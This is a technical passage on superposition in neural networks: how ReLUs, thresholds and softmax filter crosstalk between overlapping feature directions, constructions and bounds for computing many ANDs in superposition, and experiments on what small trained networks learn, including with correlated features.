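If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the output shows both features at half strength. With values of 1 and 0.4, the output is 0.8, 0 and 0, so the weaker feature is lost. If all three features have value 1, their directions add up to the zero vector and all three outputs are zero.

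An opposite pair stores two features in one dimension, along w and −w. The activation is f₁ − f₂, and the outputs are ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly correct. If both features have value 1, they cancel, and the activation is zero, the same as when neither feature is active.

No decoder could repair that last error, because the activation no longer contains the information. The 120° arrangement retains enough information to recover the feature values as long as at most two features are active. Subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from each and dividing by 1.5 gives the original values, so 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0. A ReLU cannot do this because it handles each readout separately.

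An opposite pair can still store two sparse features in one dimension with little error. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has a value of 0 or 1. The ReLU is wrong only when both are present, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. This leaves p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder leaves half unexplained at any p. Shi and colleagues use the same contrast to show that whether a dimension can hold two features depends on the decoder.

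The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and always output the average value of the other. In this example, sharing has the lower total error when p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, and found that the networks switched abruptly between these solutions as sparsity and importance varied.

### One feature active, or both

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the network has to avoid detecting the other. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and each distorts the other's readout. The outputs below are for a pair of features with directions of length one, no bias and values of 1 when active:

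| Overlap | Output with only feature 1 active | Output with both active |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (opposite) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| −0.5 (120° apart) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 (60° apart) | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

A ReLU removes alternating interference when the overlap is negative, but it does not remove simultaneous interference. When only one feature is active, positive overlap causes a false signal for the other. When both are active, it exaggerates their values, but both are still detected. Positive overlap is therefore more harmful only for features that rarely occur together. For features that usually occur together, negative overlap can be worse because they may cancel each other out.

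The toy networks also limited how many features could interfere with each other at once. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with each group perpendicular to the others. A feature in an opposite pair receives crosstalk only from its partner, no matter how many other features are active. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model, so it may not appear in language models.

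Language models have large families of features that cannot occur together. A model receives text in tokens, so its early layers have to recognise that two tokens form a unit such as "social security". Only one sequence of a given length can end at any position, so features for different sequences of that length are mutually exclusive, and only alternating interference can arise between them.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds in Pythia, a family of open language models. The neurons they found also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so its activation alone doesn't show which phrase is present. Adding up the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The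 three neurons rarely respond to the same unrelated phrase, so a threshold on the sum can reject a phrase that activates only one of them.

Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of such filtering in the weights. In an idealised construction for storing many exclusive features, neurons have large input weights and large negative biases. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. Neither finding settles how the network itself uses these neurons, because the researchers chose the three neurons and added up the activations themselves, and large weights with negative biases could have other causes.

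### A threshold applied to 20,000 features

With many features, the crosstalk in a readout is a sum of many small terms, and whether a threshold can remove it depends mainly on how many features are active. Take 20,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, give every active feature the value 1, and count a feature as present if its tied readout exceeds 0.5. By the √(s/d) estimate, treating crosstalk as following a bell curve, the expected errors are as follows:

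| Active features | Typical crosstalk | False positives per input | Active features missed per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 39 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 253 | 0.6 |

With ten active features, a false positive occurs on roughly one input in 175. With fifty active features, about 300 readouts exceed the threshold, but only 49 belong to active features. The feature directions and their overlaps are the same in every row.

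Typical crosstalk only doubles from the first row to the last, but false positives increase about 40,000-fold because the tail of a bell curve falls off so steeply. A network near the limit could therefore go from almost no errors to hundreds when an input has only a few times as many active features.

Moving the threshold does not eliminate the errors in the last row. Raising it to 0.8 cuts false positives from 253 to between three and four, but the readout then misses about nine of the fifty active features.

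The total number of features matters much less than the number active at once. With 20,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, up to 16 can be active before false positives average more than one per input. With two million features, the limit falls only to ten.

A fixed threshold can also fail when features differ in strength. A single active feature with a value of 10 produces typical crosstalk of 0.32, which is enough for more than 1,100 false positives. A feature with a value of 0.4 stays below the threshold even without any crosstalk. A fixed threshold therefore works only if the weakest feature that matters is clearly stronger than the crosstalk from the strongest ones. If the active features are related to the one being read, so that their overlaps with it mostly share a sign, the crosstalk can exceed the threshold with far fewer of them active.

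### Exact values and on/off values

In the first row of the table, the threshold succeeds even though every linear readout is far from the true value. Borobia and colleagues compare two standards. The first is how close the readouts come to the true values. The second is only whether each readout lies on the correct side of a threshold, which is enough when features are either on or off.

With more features than dimensions, no linear readout can meet the first standard exactly. Borobia and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error for uniformly random sets of s active features, each with value 1. If every reader receives its own feature at full strength, the sum of the squared errors of all n readouts, averaged over these sets, is at least

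s(n − s)(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

For 20,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and ten active features, the bound on squared error is 190, while the squares of the true values add up to only 10. Almost all of this error consists of small readouts for absent features, and a threshold of 0.5 sets nearly all of them to zero.

The condition on signal strength matters because scaling down a reader can make its crosstalk arbitrarily small. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions 120° apart. Scaling one reader down to a tenth of its length and the other two to a twentieth leaves no crosstalk coefficient above 0.05. But the signals shrink by the same factors, so crosstalk is still half as large as the signal in every readout.

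For the on/off standard, they give a condition that guarantees a correct answer on every input. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, in magnitude, and let ν be the most that the unexplained part of the activation can add to or subtract from a readout. With tied readers of length one and a threshold of 0.5, all n readouts are correct if

sμ + ν < 1/2.

An absent feature's readout is at most sμ + ν, because each of the s active features contributes at most μ. A present feature's readout is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ − ν, because only the other s − 1 active features can reduce it. The condition sμ + ν < 1/2 therefore keeps every absent feature's readout below 0.5 and every present feature's readout above it. Every readout can tolerate additional error smaller than the margin, 1/2 − (sμ + ν).

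At realistic sizes, this guarantee covers very few active features. For the 20,000 random directions, μ is about 0.18, so the condition holds for at most two active features, compared with sixteen under the typical-case estimate.

Borobia and colleagues also apply the condition to d² random directions, using the bound μ ≤ 6√(log d/d), which holds with high probability when d is large. At d = 1,000, this bound is 0.499, so the condition holds for one active feature, with almost no room for ν, and fails for two. Guaranteeing ten with the same formula would require about 174,000 dimensions. But the bell-curve estimate for a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions suggests that eleven features can be active with about one false positive per input.

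The gap arises because the guarantee has to cover the worst combination of active features. Borobia and colleagues also prove a typical-case theorem, in which crosstalk grows with √s instead of s. With d² random directions, a threshold can then handle a number of active features that grows as d/log d, almost in proportion to the dimension. But the theorem's probability is over random draws of both the directions and the active features, so it doesn't apply directly to a trained network, whose directions are fixed and not random.

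For a fixed set of directions, the worst case can be calculated exactly. For each feature, the calculation finds how many features can be active while a single linear reader with a threshold still gives the right answer on every input. It uses the best reader for each feature instead of a tied one. For 800 random directions in 400 dimensions, the hardest feature to read remained readable with up to about eight features active. In small networks of the same size, the limit was about ten when the networks were trained to reduce the fourth power of the error. Networks trained on squared error failed as soon as two features were active, because some of their directions were much shorter than the rest.

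They applied a cruder version of this test to the 40 published sets of directions described earlier, most of them from SAEs. Failure for at least one feature was certain at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than in random sets of the same shape. The random sets also fail this strict test at the numbers of active features that the SAEs normally use, so only the difference between the published and random sets is informative. It shows that some learned features are harder to read than expected by chance, but one unreadable combination is little evidence of how often a readout fails on real text.

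### What different filters let through

A ReLU with a negative bias and a true threshold remove the same small crosstalk but treat the remaining readouts differently. With a bias of −0.5, the ReLU turns a readout of 1.1 into 0.6 and one of 0.9 into 0.4. The difference of 0.2 remains, though it may be entirely crosstalk. A threshold that returns only 0 or 1 gives 1 in both cases, so it also removes the errors on features that are present. However, it discards any real difference in strength. This doesn't matter for a feature that is simply on or off, but a feature such as how formal a text is would lose its information about degree.

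Many language models, including the Pythia models, use a smoothed version of the ReLU called GELU. It turns −0.5 into −0.15 instead of zero, so some negative crosstalk gets through, although large negative values still come out close to zero.

For a ReLU to filter crosstalk, its input must also be close to the readout of a single feature, as in the toy model, where each output neuron reads one feature. If each neuron instead mixes many features, the ReLU can destroy information that a later readout needs. Borobia and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes with thresholds to the activations of small networks before the ReLU, and comparing them with the networks' own thresholded outputs. With random, untrained directions, the probes could handle between about 2.5 and 11 more active features than the networks, depending on width. For networks trained on the fourth power of the error,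 the probes' advantage was at most a quarter of a feature on average, and at the largest width the networks did better. Training had apparently arranged the directions so that the ReLU did little damage.

These comparisons are sensitive to how researchers set the threshold. In the first version of their paper, Borobia and colleagues reported that the ReLU reduced the number of active features trained networks could handle by one. They withdrew the claim after finding that an error in their threshold selection had lowered that number by up to five. Their trained networks also often beat the linear probes, but they do not conclude that the networks read features better than any linear probe could. The networks' own output layer is a linear map followed by a threshold, so a probe that does equally well must exist, and the fitting procedure failed to find it.

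A softmax instead filters by comparing readouts with each other. It takes the exponential of each readout and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every readout leaves the outputs unchanged, so a softmax removes crosstalk that adds equally to every readout, which a fixed threshold does not.

A softmax removes crosstalk only if the scores differ enough. Suppose one of the 20,000 features is active, with value 1, and the rest have only their typical crosstalk of 0.03. A softmax on the raw readouts gives the active feature about 0.01% of the total, because the thousands of near-zero scores together outweigh it. If the network first multiplies the readouts by 20, the active feature receives more than 99.9%. But a second active feature with value 0.5 would then receive only about 0.005%, so a softmax is a poor way to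 report several features at once, though it works well for choosing one option.

Keeping only the largest readout is the extreme case. If 100 directions of length one are spaced evenly around a circle in a plane and one feature is active, its readout is the largest, although it exceeds its neighbours' readouts by only 0.002. A ReLU without a bias would also let through 48 absent features, and a threshold of 0.5 would still let through 32. But if two features 36° apart are active with equal values, the largest readout belongs to an absent feature halfway between them.

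This example raises an objection to claims that a linear network can hold features in superposition without any nonlinearity. On the circle, a linear readout gives the active feature's value exactly, so a loss that checks only that readout is zero however many features the circle holds. But the squared readouts of the 99 absent features sum to 49, compared with 1 for the active one. A loss that counts every feature, such as the one Elhage and colleagues used, would penalise this heavily. A loss restricted to the active feature, or an evaluation that takes the largest readout, does the filtering that a ReLU would otherwise have to do, so the method still relies on a nonlinearity outside the network.

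This objection seems right for any layer whose readouts feed into further computation, because the next layer receives the false readouts together with the true one, with nothing to mark which are false. It is weaker at the end of a language model, where a softmax does turn the scores into a choice of next token. The usual training loss there depends only on the probability of the correct token, but crosstalk that raises a wrong token's score lowers that probability and so still increases the loss.

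## Keeping errors small across several layers of computation

Computing new features is harder than storing old ones because any crosstalk in one layer's output becomes an error in the next layer's input, and that layer then adds errors of its own.

The logical AND shows how quickly errors can grow. An AND of two features is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, as in "this text is French and it is a legal document". If the two readouts x₁ and x₂ are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND without error. If each readout can be wrong by up to ε, the neuron can output as much as (1 + ε) + ε − 1 = 2ε instead of 0 when only one feature is present. It can also be wrong by 2ε when both are present. A second layer of ANDs that takes these outputs as inputs can be wrong by 4ε. After six layers, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.64, and a threshold of 0.5 no longer separates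 present features from absent ones.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as represented only if some linear readout is within a fixed error ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every input. This is stricter than requiring each readout to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The stricter standard is needed because a ReLU layer is continuous, so it can turn readouts just below and just above the threshold into clean zeros and ones only with very large weights, which also amplify other errors.

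### Computing many ANDs with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues' main example is the universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of n features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Their construction uses far fewer when at most s features are active at once.

Each neuron gets a random subset of the features, with each feature included with probability p. The neuron's input weight is 1 for features in its subset and 0 for the rest. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its output is 0 if at most one feature in its subset is active, 1 if two are active, 2 if three are active, and so on.

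To read off the AND of features i and j, a linear reader averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. A layer of d neurons has about p²d of these. If only i and j are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average is also 1.

The errors come from other active features in the same subsets. If i is active and j is not, a neuron in the group should output zero, but it outputs 1 if its subset contains another active feature. With s active features, this adds (s − 1)p to the readout on average. If both i and j are active, the others add (s − 2)p on average to the correct value of 1. If neither is active, a neuron gives a false signal only if its subset contains two other active features, which is much rarer.

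Take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, five active features and p = 0.05. Each pair then shares about 25 neurons, and the readouts average as follows:

| Features i and j | Correct value | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither active | 0 | 0.02 |
| One active | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both active | 1 | 1.15 |

The 10,000 neurons represent almost fifty times as many ANDs, with a wide gap between the values for true and false ANDs. The errors all have the same sign, because extra active features can only raise a neuron's output.

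A smaller p reduces the error, but if p is too small, some pairs share no neurons. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²n/√d, so each pair shares about log⁴n neurons. For a fixed s, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing the error to ε therefore requires about 1/ε² neurons, times a power of log n.

The proof uses log⁸n/ε² neurons for n features and an error of ε, and the eighth power matters at realistic sizes. For 20,000 features and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about nine billion neurons if the unstated constant is 1, while one neuron per pair of features would take only 200 million. The theorem describes how the number of neurons grows for very large n, so it doesn't determine how wide a particular language model has to be. Hänni and colleagues list the asymptotic form of their results among the limitations.

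### When the inputs are also in superposition

So far, each input feature has had its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, a neuron has to read every feature in its subset from the activation vector and add up the readouts. Absent features also contribute to this sum, because each of their readouts contains some crosstalk.

A rough estimate shows the cost. Ignoring logarithms and treating s as fixed, p is about 1/√d, so each subset contains about n/√d features. Each readout has typical crosstalk of 1/√d. If these errors have random signs, their sum is about

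√(n/√d) × 1/√d = √n/d^(3/4).

This is small only if d is well above n^(2/3). The total number of features doesn't affect the typical crosstalk in a single readout, but it matters here because each neuron combines thousands of readouts, most of them for absent features. Hänni and colleagues give a width of n^(2/3) for this case in their abstract, but their single-layer theorem gives a smaller width, √n/ε², again apart from logarithmic factors.

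They also prove that a layer with random weights represents all the ANDs. In such a layer, two given features push some neurons in the same direction and others in opposite directions. When both features are active, the ReLU outputs of the same-direction neurons are larger on average, so a readout that adds these outputs and subtracts those of the other neurons recovers the AND. The random weights act directly on the activation vector, so absent features add nothing. But the layer does not remove incoming errors. In the theorem for inputs in superposition, the bound on the output error includes the input error multiplied by √s, so errors can still build up from layer to layer.

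### A layer that corrects errors

To stop this growth, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. It takes a noisy encoding of the features and writes a cleaner encoding of the same features, in four steps:

1. Assign each feature a random set of about √(d/s) of the d output coordinates, with a random sign for each coordinate in the set.
2. Read every feature from the noisy activation vector, and add its readout, with the assigned sign, to each coordinate in its set.
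3. Round every coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
4. Use the signed set of coordinates, suitably scaled, as the feature's new write direction.

Rounding corrects small errors in the readouts. A combination of eight ReLUs forms a staircase function that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number from −2 to 2 and rises steeply in between. Perfect readouts would make every coordinate a whole number, so if the errors in a coordinate add up to less than 1/3, rounding restores that number exactly.

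The output still has some crosstalk because the new write directions overlap. Three active features that share a coordinate can also add up to 3, which the staircase cuts to 2, though this is rare when few features are active. The new readout error is about √(s/d), up to a logarithmic factor, and doesn't depend on the old error. Each correcting layer replaces the accumulated error with a new error of known size. This works at any depth, as long as the error never exceeds the tolerance between correcting layers.

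With a million coordinates and two million features, ten of them active, each feature uses about 316 coordinates and each coordinate is shared by about 632 features. If the typical readout error is 0.003, the errors in one coordinate add up to about 0.08, and rounding removes them almost everywhere. With twenty million features, more than 6,000 share each coordinate. The errors then typically add up to 0.25, and nearly one coordinate in five rounds to the wrong number. The asymptotic statement also leaves out the size of the staircases, which take eight million ReLUs, more than the number of features in the two-million-feature case.

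The same arithmetic as before limits the number of features, n. Errors from many readouts add up in each coordinate, so for a fixed s, n can grow no faster than d^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Borobia and colleagues also trace this scale to the amount of error the correcting step can tolerate.

Hänni and colleagues can emulate a logical circuit that is n features wide and up to any fixed power of n deep by alternating AND layers with correcting layers. The network is twice as deep as the circuit and about n^(2/3)s² wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors. It gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet the sparsity condition.

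No more than s features may be active at any stage of the circuit, including the intermediate ones, and this condition is hard to satisfy. A circuit that computed the AND of every pair of features at every stage would soon violate it, because ten active features make 45 ANDs true, and those make 990 true at the next stage. The circuit must therefore compute only some of the ANDs, chosen so that few are true at once. The required width also grows with s². Even without the logarithmic factors, a width of n^(2/3)s² is smaller than the number of features, n, only if n exceeds s⁶, which is a million when ten features are active. The features must also be either on or off, because rounding would destroy any information about how strongly each one is active.

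### How many features a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a different argument to bound what any construction can achieve. It counts the information needed to specify which computation the network should carry out.

There are n! ways to order n features, and a network needs different parameter settings to produce each one. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(n!) bits, which is roughly n log₂ n. For 20,000 features, log₂(n!) is about 257,000 bits. A square matrix with eight bits per parameter needs at least 180 rows and columns to hold that many.

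Adler and Shavit prove that the same growth applies to networks that compute n chosen ANDs of pairs of features, even when some errors are allowed. The parameters need on the order of n log n bits. If each parameter has a constant number of bits and the weight matrices are square, the number of neurons must be at least of order √(n log n). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features, although the number they can store can grow exponentially with d.

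The bound applies to a network design that must be able to compute any task in a large family, with the parameters selecting the task. It does not apply to each task separately, and some tasks, such as leaving all features in their original order, require almost no information. The universal AND also falls outside the bound because it is a single fixed task. The information about which AND to read is in the readout, which is not included in the width of the neuron layer. This is why a layer can represent all n(n − 1)/2 ANDs with so few neurons when each input has its own coordinate.

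The bound also doesn't account for crosstalk, so a network could satisfy it and still fail from interference. Adler and Shavit show that the limit is nearly achievable by constructing a network that computes n chosen ANDs without error, using on the order of √n log n neurons and a constant number of layers. Inputs, outputs and intermediate results are all in superposition, and the networks can be chained. The construction treats features differently according to how many outputs they affect. It sends features that affect few outputs to groups of neurons associated with those outputs, and the groups for different outputs overlap.

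For large n and a fixed, small number of active features, √n log n is much smaller than the n^(2/3) of Hänni and colleagues. Allowing v active features multiplies √n log n by a factor of order v2^v log n, where v2^v is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten. The construction of Hänni and colleagues grows only with the square of the number of active features, so neither construction is better in every case.

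### Exact thresholds for one layer, and a budget for many

The constructions leave constants and logarithmic factors open. Li, Jiang and colleagues determine the constants for a simpler case in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (2026). Their network stores n on/off features, s of them active, along random directions in d dimensions. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which reads the stored vector along the sum of the two features' write directions. Without crosstalk, the readout would be 0, 1 or 2, and a readout above a threshold between 1 and 2 counts as an AND. The results concern the number of dimensions in the stored vector and place no limit on the number of units.

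The required number of dimensions depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. One criterion is that the expected number of wrong ANDs goes to zero as the network grows. Another is that all the ANDs are correct with a probability that goes to one. For 1,024 active features among 1,024⁴ (about a trillion), the formulas give approximately these numbers of dimensions:

| Threshold | Expected errors near zero | All ANDs correct, almost always |
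|---|---|---|
| Halfway, at 1.5 | 568,000 | 511,000 |
| Best choice | 378,000 | 355,000 |

The best threshold in this example is about 1.6. It is above 1.5 because pairs with one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, and so produce more extreme crosstalk. In simulations with these numbers of features, at a width somewhat above the limit for the best threshold, a threshold chosen this way got every AND right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with two trials for the halfway threshold of 1.5.

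The two criteria differ because errors occur together. If one absent feature receives unusually strong crosstalk, its ANDs with many active features all fail together. A rare input can therefore produce an enormous number of errors while most inputs produce none, which can make the average error count a poor guide to how often a computation fails. In one extreme setting, all 4,096 simulated trials were free of errors, although the expected number of errors was about 10¹⁹.

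Li and colleagues also compare computing ANDs directly with recovering the individual features first. In the same example, thresholds can recover every feature with about 128,000 dimensions, and exact logic can then compute the ANDs. Direct computation takes almost three times as many dimensions, because each decision combines two uncertain readouts before thresholds have removed their errors. Recovering the features first requires an extra layer with a unit for every feature.

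All these results assume that the active features are unrelated to the random directions. If an adversary can choose the active features after seeing the directions, the required number of dimensions grows with s² log n instead of s log n.

For several layers, Li and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Suppose that each layer adds its active outputs to a residual stream. Let K be the largest number of active entries in the stream before any read, and let Q be the total number of reads across all layers. For ANDs with the threshold halfway, their condition amounts to slightly more than

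16K log Q

dimensions. With 100 active entries and a billion reads, this is about 33,000 dimensions. A thousand times as many reads would take only a third more, but doubling the number of active entries would double the requirement.

Errors don't accumulate here because each unit outputs exactly 0 or 1. If every read so far has been correct, the stream contains exactly the intended features, and only crosstalk among them can disturb the next read. The proof therefore only has to bound the chance that any single read fails. But entries written by earlier layers stay in the stream and count towards K, so crosstalk still grows with depth. The directions must also be random, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their reliability results extend to learned directions.

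### What small trained networks learn

Unlike a hand-built construction, a trained network has whatever weights reduced its loss. In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input feature. The features took values between −1 and 1, and both the hidden layer and the output had ReLUs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two hidden neurons per feature are enough to compute the answer exactly. When the features were sparse, the trained networks instead shared neurons among several features.

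In asymmetric superposition, two features interfere with each other unequally. If features a and b share a neuron and all weights are 1, the output for b receives a's full value when only a is active, and vice versa. If the input weights are instead 2 for a and 1/2 for b, and the output weights are 1/2 for a and 2 for b, each feature still reaches its own output at full strength, because 2 × 1/2 = 1. But the interference from b to a falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while the interference from a to b rises to 2 × 2 = 4.

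The large crosstalk is easier to remove, because a second neuron that responds to a can subtract it from the output for b. The subtraction doesn't need to be exact, because if it is too large, the total is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. The crosstalk of 1/4 remains, with a sixteenth of the original squared error. But when both features are active, subtracting too much weakens the output for b. These weights are only an illustration, but they show how a trained layer can turn harmful positive crosstalk into negative crosstalk that the next ReLU removes.

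Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND. Most had 1,000 neurons to compute the 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were active. Each input and output had its own coordinate, so the experiment tested whether features would share neurons when the input had no superposition. The training loss gave equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two active features.

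The networks solved the task, but with a different circuit from the one Hänni and colleagues had constructed. Training connected every neuron to all of the inputs, whereas the constructed circuit connects each neuron to only a small subset. Each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore form four groups, according to which of the two weights each input has. A readout adds the outputs of the groups in which the two weights are equal and subtracts the outputs of the groups in which they differ. With suitable scaling, this gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, plus noise from the other active inputs. Averaging over all the neurons reduces the noise.

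Newgas estimates that the noise variance of this dense circuit grows as s²/d. When few inputs are active, this is lower than in the sparse construction, where each AND uses only a small part of the layer. The networks kept the dense circuit even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron. With ten or more active inputs, training began to find poor solutions, such as outputs that only added the two inputs. Networks with a frozen random first layer developed a similar pattern of readout weights, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Much of the result may therefore come from what can already be read from a random layer.

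The evidence is more contested for a model that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one per input feature, with only 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested that it was computing all 100 functions in superposition.

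Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the advantage came instead from cancelling crosstalk between features. In the original model, a fixed random matrix writes the 100 features into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The features' directions overlap slightly, so reading one feature from the stream also picks up crosstalk from the others. The network's target contains no crosstalk, so the neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling it. In effect, they have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x) alone, where the matrix M describes the cancellation.

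When Bhagat and colleagues removed the matrix M from the target, the networks no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without M, so M did more than help training find a better solution. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and random matrices had a similar effect. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by M.

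This is strong evidence that the original result depended on an accidental property of the set-up. Part of the mechanism remains unexplained, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full reduction in loss. The evidence also doesn't rule out computation in superposition under a different training objective.

Heimersheim, a co-author of both the original model and the critique, then tested such an objective with Ferreira da Silva. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that 50 neurons appear to compute all 100 functions when training minimises the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Each feature in the trained network has a code that specifies which neurons respond to it, and a linear reader decodes the result. A description of the network with these codes and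 only three other numbers recovers most of its performance. Networks built from hand-designed codes confirmed the description.

The choice of loss plausibly matters because it determines how heavily large errors count relative to small ones. One error of 1 and ten errors of 0.32 have about the same total squared error, but with fourth powers the single large error produces about ten times as much loss as the ten small ones combined. A squared loss therefore discourages a network less from ignoring half of its features, while a fourth-power loss favours many small errors, which a later threshold can remove.

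Both titles are hedged, and the two results are compatible. The same small architecture can ignore half of the functions or share neurons among all of them, depending on the loss. A construction can prove that a layer of a given width can suppress crosstalk, but it doesn't show which of these solutions training will find. For the universal AND, training found a different circuit from the proposed one.

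It is also not enough to show that an AND can be read from a layer, because random layers pass that test too. The trained networks of Elhage and colleagues, Newgas, and Braun and colleagues all have a single hidden layer, so errors cannot build up over many layers. Experiments on deeper networks, such as language models, are needed to find out whether training ever produces a correcting step like the one Hänni and colleagues designed.

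## Whether training separates features that occur together

The constructions in the previous section assume that the active features are unrelated, which is rarely true of text. A report on a football match is likely to contain "goal", "striker" and "league" together, and unlikely to contain "soprano". If a network only had to keep crosstalk small, training should place features that are often active together at right angles, because they would otherwise distort each other's readouts. Features that never occur together could point in opposite directions without interfering, because a ReLU sets the negative crosstalk to zero.

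As predicted, small networks trained on artificial features mostly separate features that occur together. Networks trained on real text often place related features close together instead, in part because crosstalk between them can make a readout more accurate.

### Correlated features in small networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the prediction with their ReLU copying model. In their correlated sets, the features are either all present or all absent, but the values of present features vary independently between 0 and 1. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature is present at a time.

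When networks stored two correlated pairs of features in a plane, they put the members of each pair at right angles, so each feature shared its axis with a feature from the other pair. With two anticorrelated pairs, they put the members of each pair in opposite directions. A larger network stored two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. When only one set was active, there was almost no crosstalk, even though the network stored twice as many features as dimensions.

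Three correlated pairs in a plane cannot all have perpendicular partners and still stay out of each other's way. The six directions instead formed a hexagon, with partners next to each other. To see why this is better than placing partners opposite each other, suppose that two partners are 60° apart and that each direction has a squared length of 2/3. The readout of feature a is then

(2/3)fₐ + (1/3)f_b.

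If both features have the value 1, both readouts are exactly 1, and a third of each readout comes from the other feature. If the features had opposite directions, they would cancel to zero. The readouts become inaccurate when the values differ. For example, values of 1 and 0.4 give readouts of 0.8 and 0.6, because crosstalk pulls them towards each other.

When features were present more often, the networks merged paired features into a single direction, which preserves the sum of their values but loses the difference. None of the three pairs merged when features were present on less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged at around 25%. A network that merges features this way behaves like principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which data vary most.

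### Crosstalk that carries the right answer

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text. Their vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each input covers a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears in the block and 0 if it doesn't. The network has to compress this list and reconstruct it. Each word is a feature, so the researchers know every feature and how often any two occur together.

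In this setting crosstalk can be constructive, meaning that it pushes a readout towards the correct value. Leave out the ReLU for a moment, and measure each value from its average, which the biases can supply. If ℓᵢ is the length of wᵢ, an exact reconstruction requires

ℓᵢ²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ = fᵢ,

so the crosstalk, which is the sum on the left, must equal

(1 − ℓᵢ²)fᵢ.

The crosstalk is then a fixed fraction of the readout's correct value. It makes up the difference between that value and the feature's own contribution, so it never adds an error.

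Such a reconstruction is possible when the features' covariance matrix, which records how their values vary together, has rank at most d. This means d underlying quantities determine all n values through a linear formula. The best linear network projects its input onto the d directions of greatest variation. If the data don't vary in any other direction, the projection leaves every input unchanged.

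If four words always occur together in the training data, one dimension can hold all four, each with a direction of length 1/2. When the words are present, each readout receives 1/4 from its own word and 3/4 from the other three, which adds up to the correct value of 1. There is no error, even though the cosine between every pair of directions is 1, the largest possible. But if one of the words occurs alone, all four readouts are 0.25 whichever word it is, so the network cannot distinguish them. The overlap is harmless only while the words keep occurring together, as they did in training.

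Real text follows such patterns only approximately, so the readouts still contain some error, including false signals for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false signals, so the network can use the helpful crosstalk between related words while suppressing much of the rest.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours projecting features onto d dimensions over relying on thresholds alone. A network that relies on thresholds alone needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it represents, so the squared lengths for n features add up to about n. For a projection onto d dimensions, they add up to exactly d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. The smaller total is only an advantage if 200 dimensions capture most of the variation, which depends on the data.

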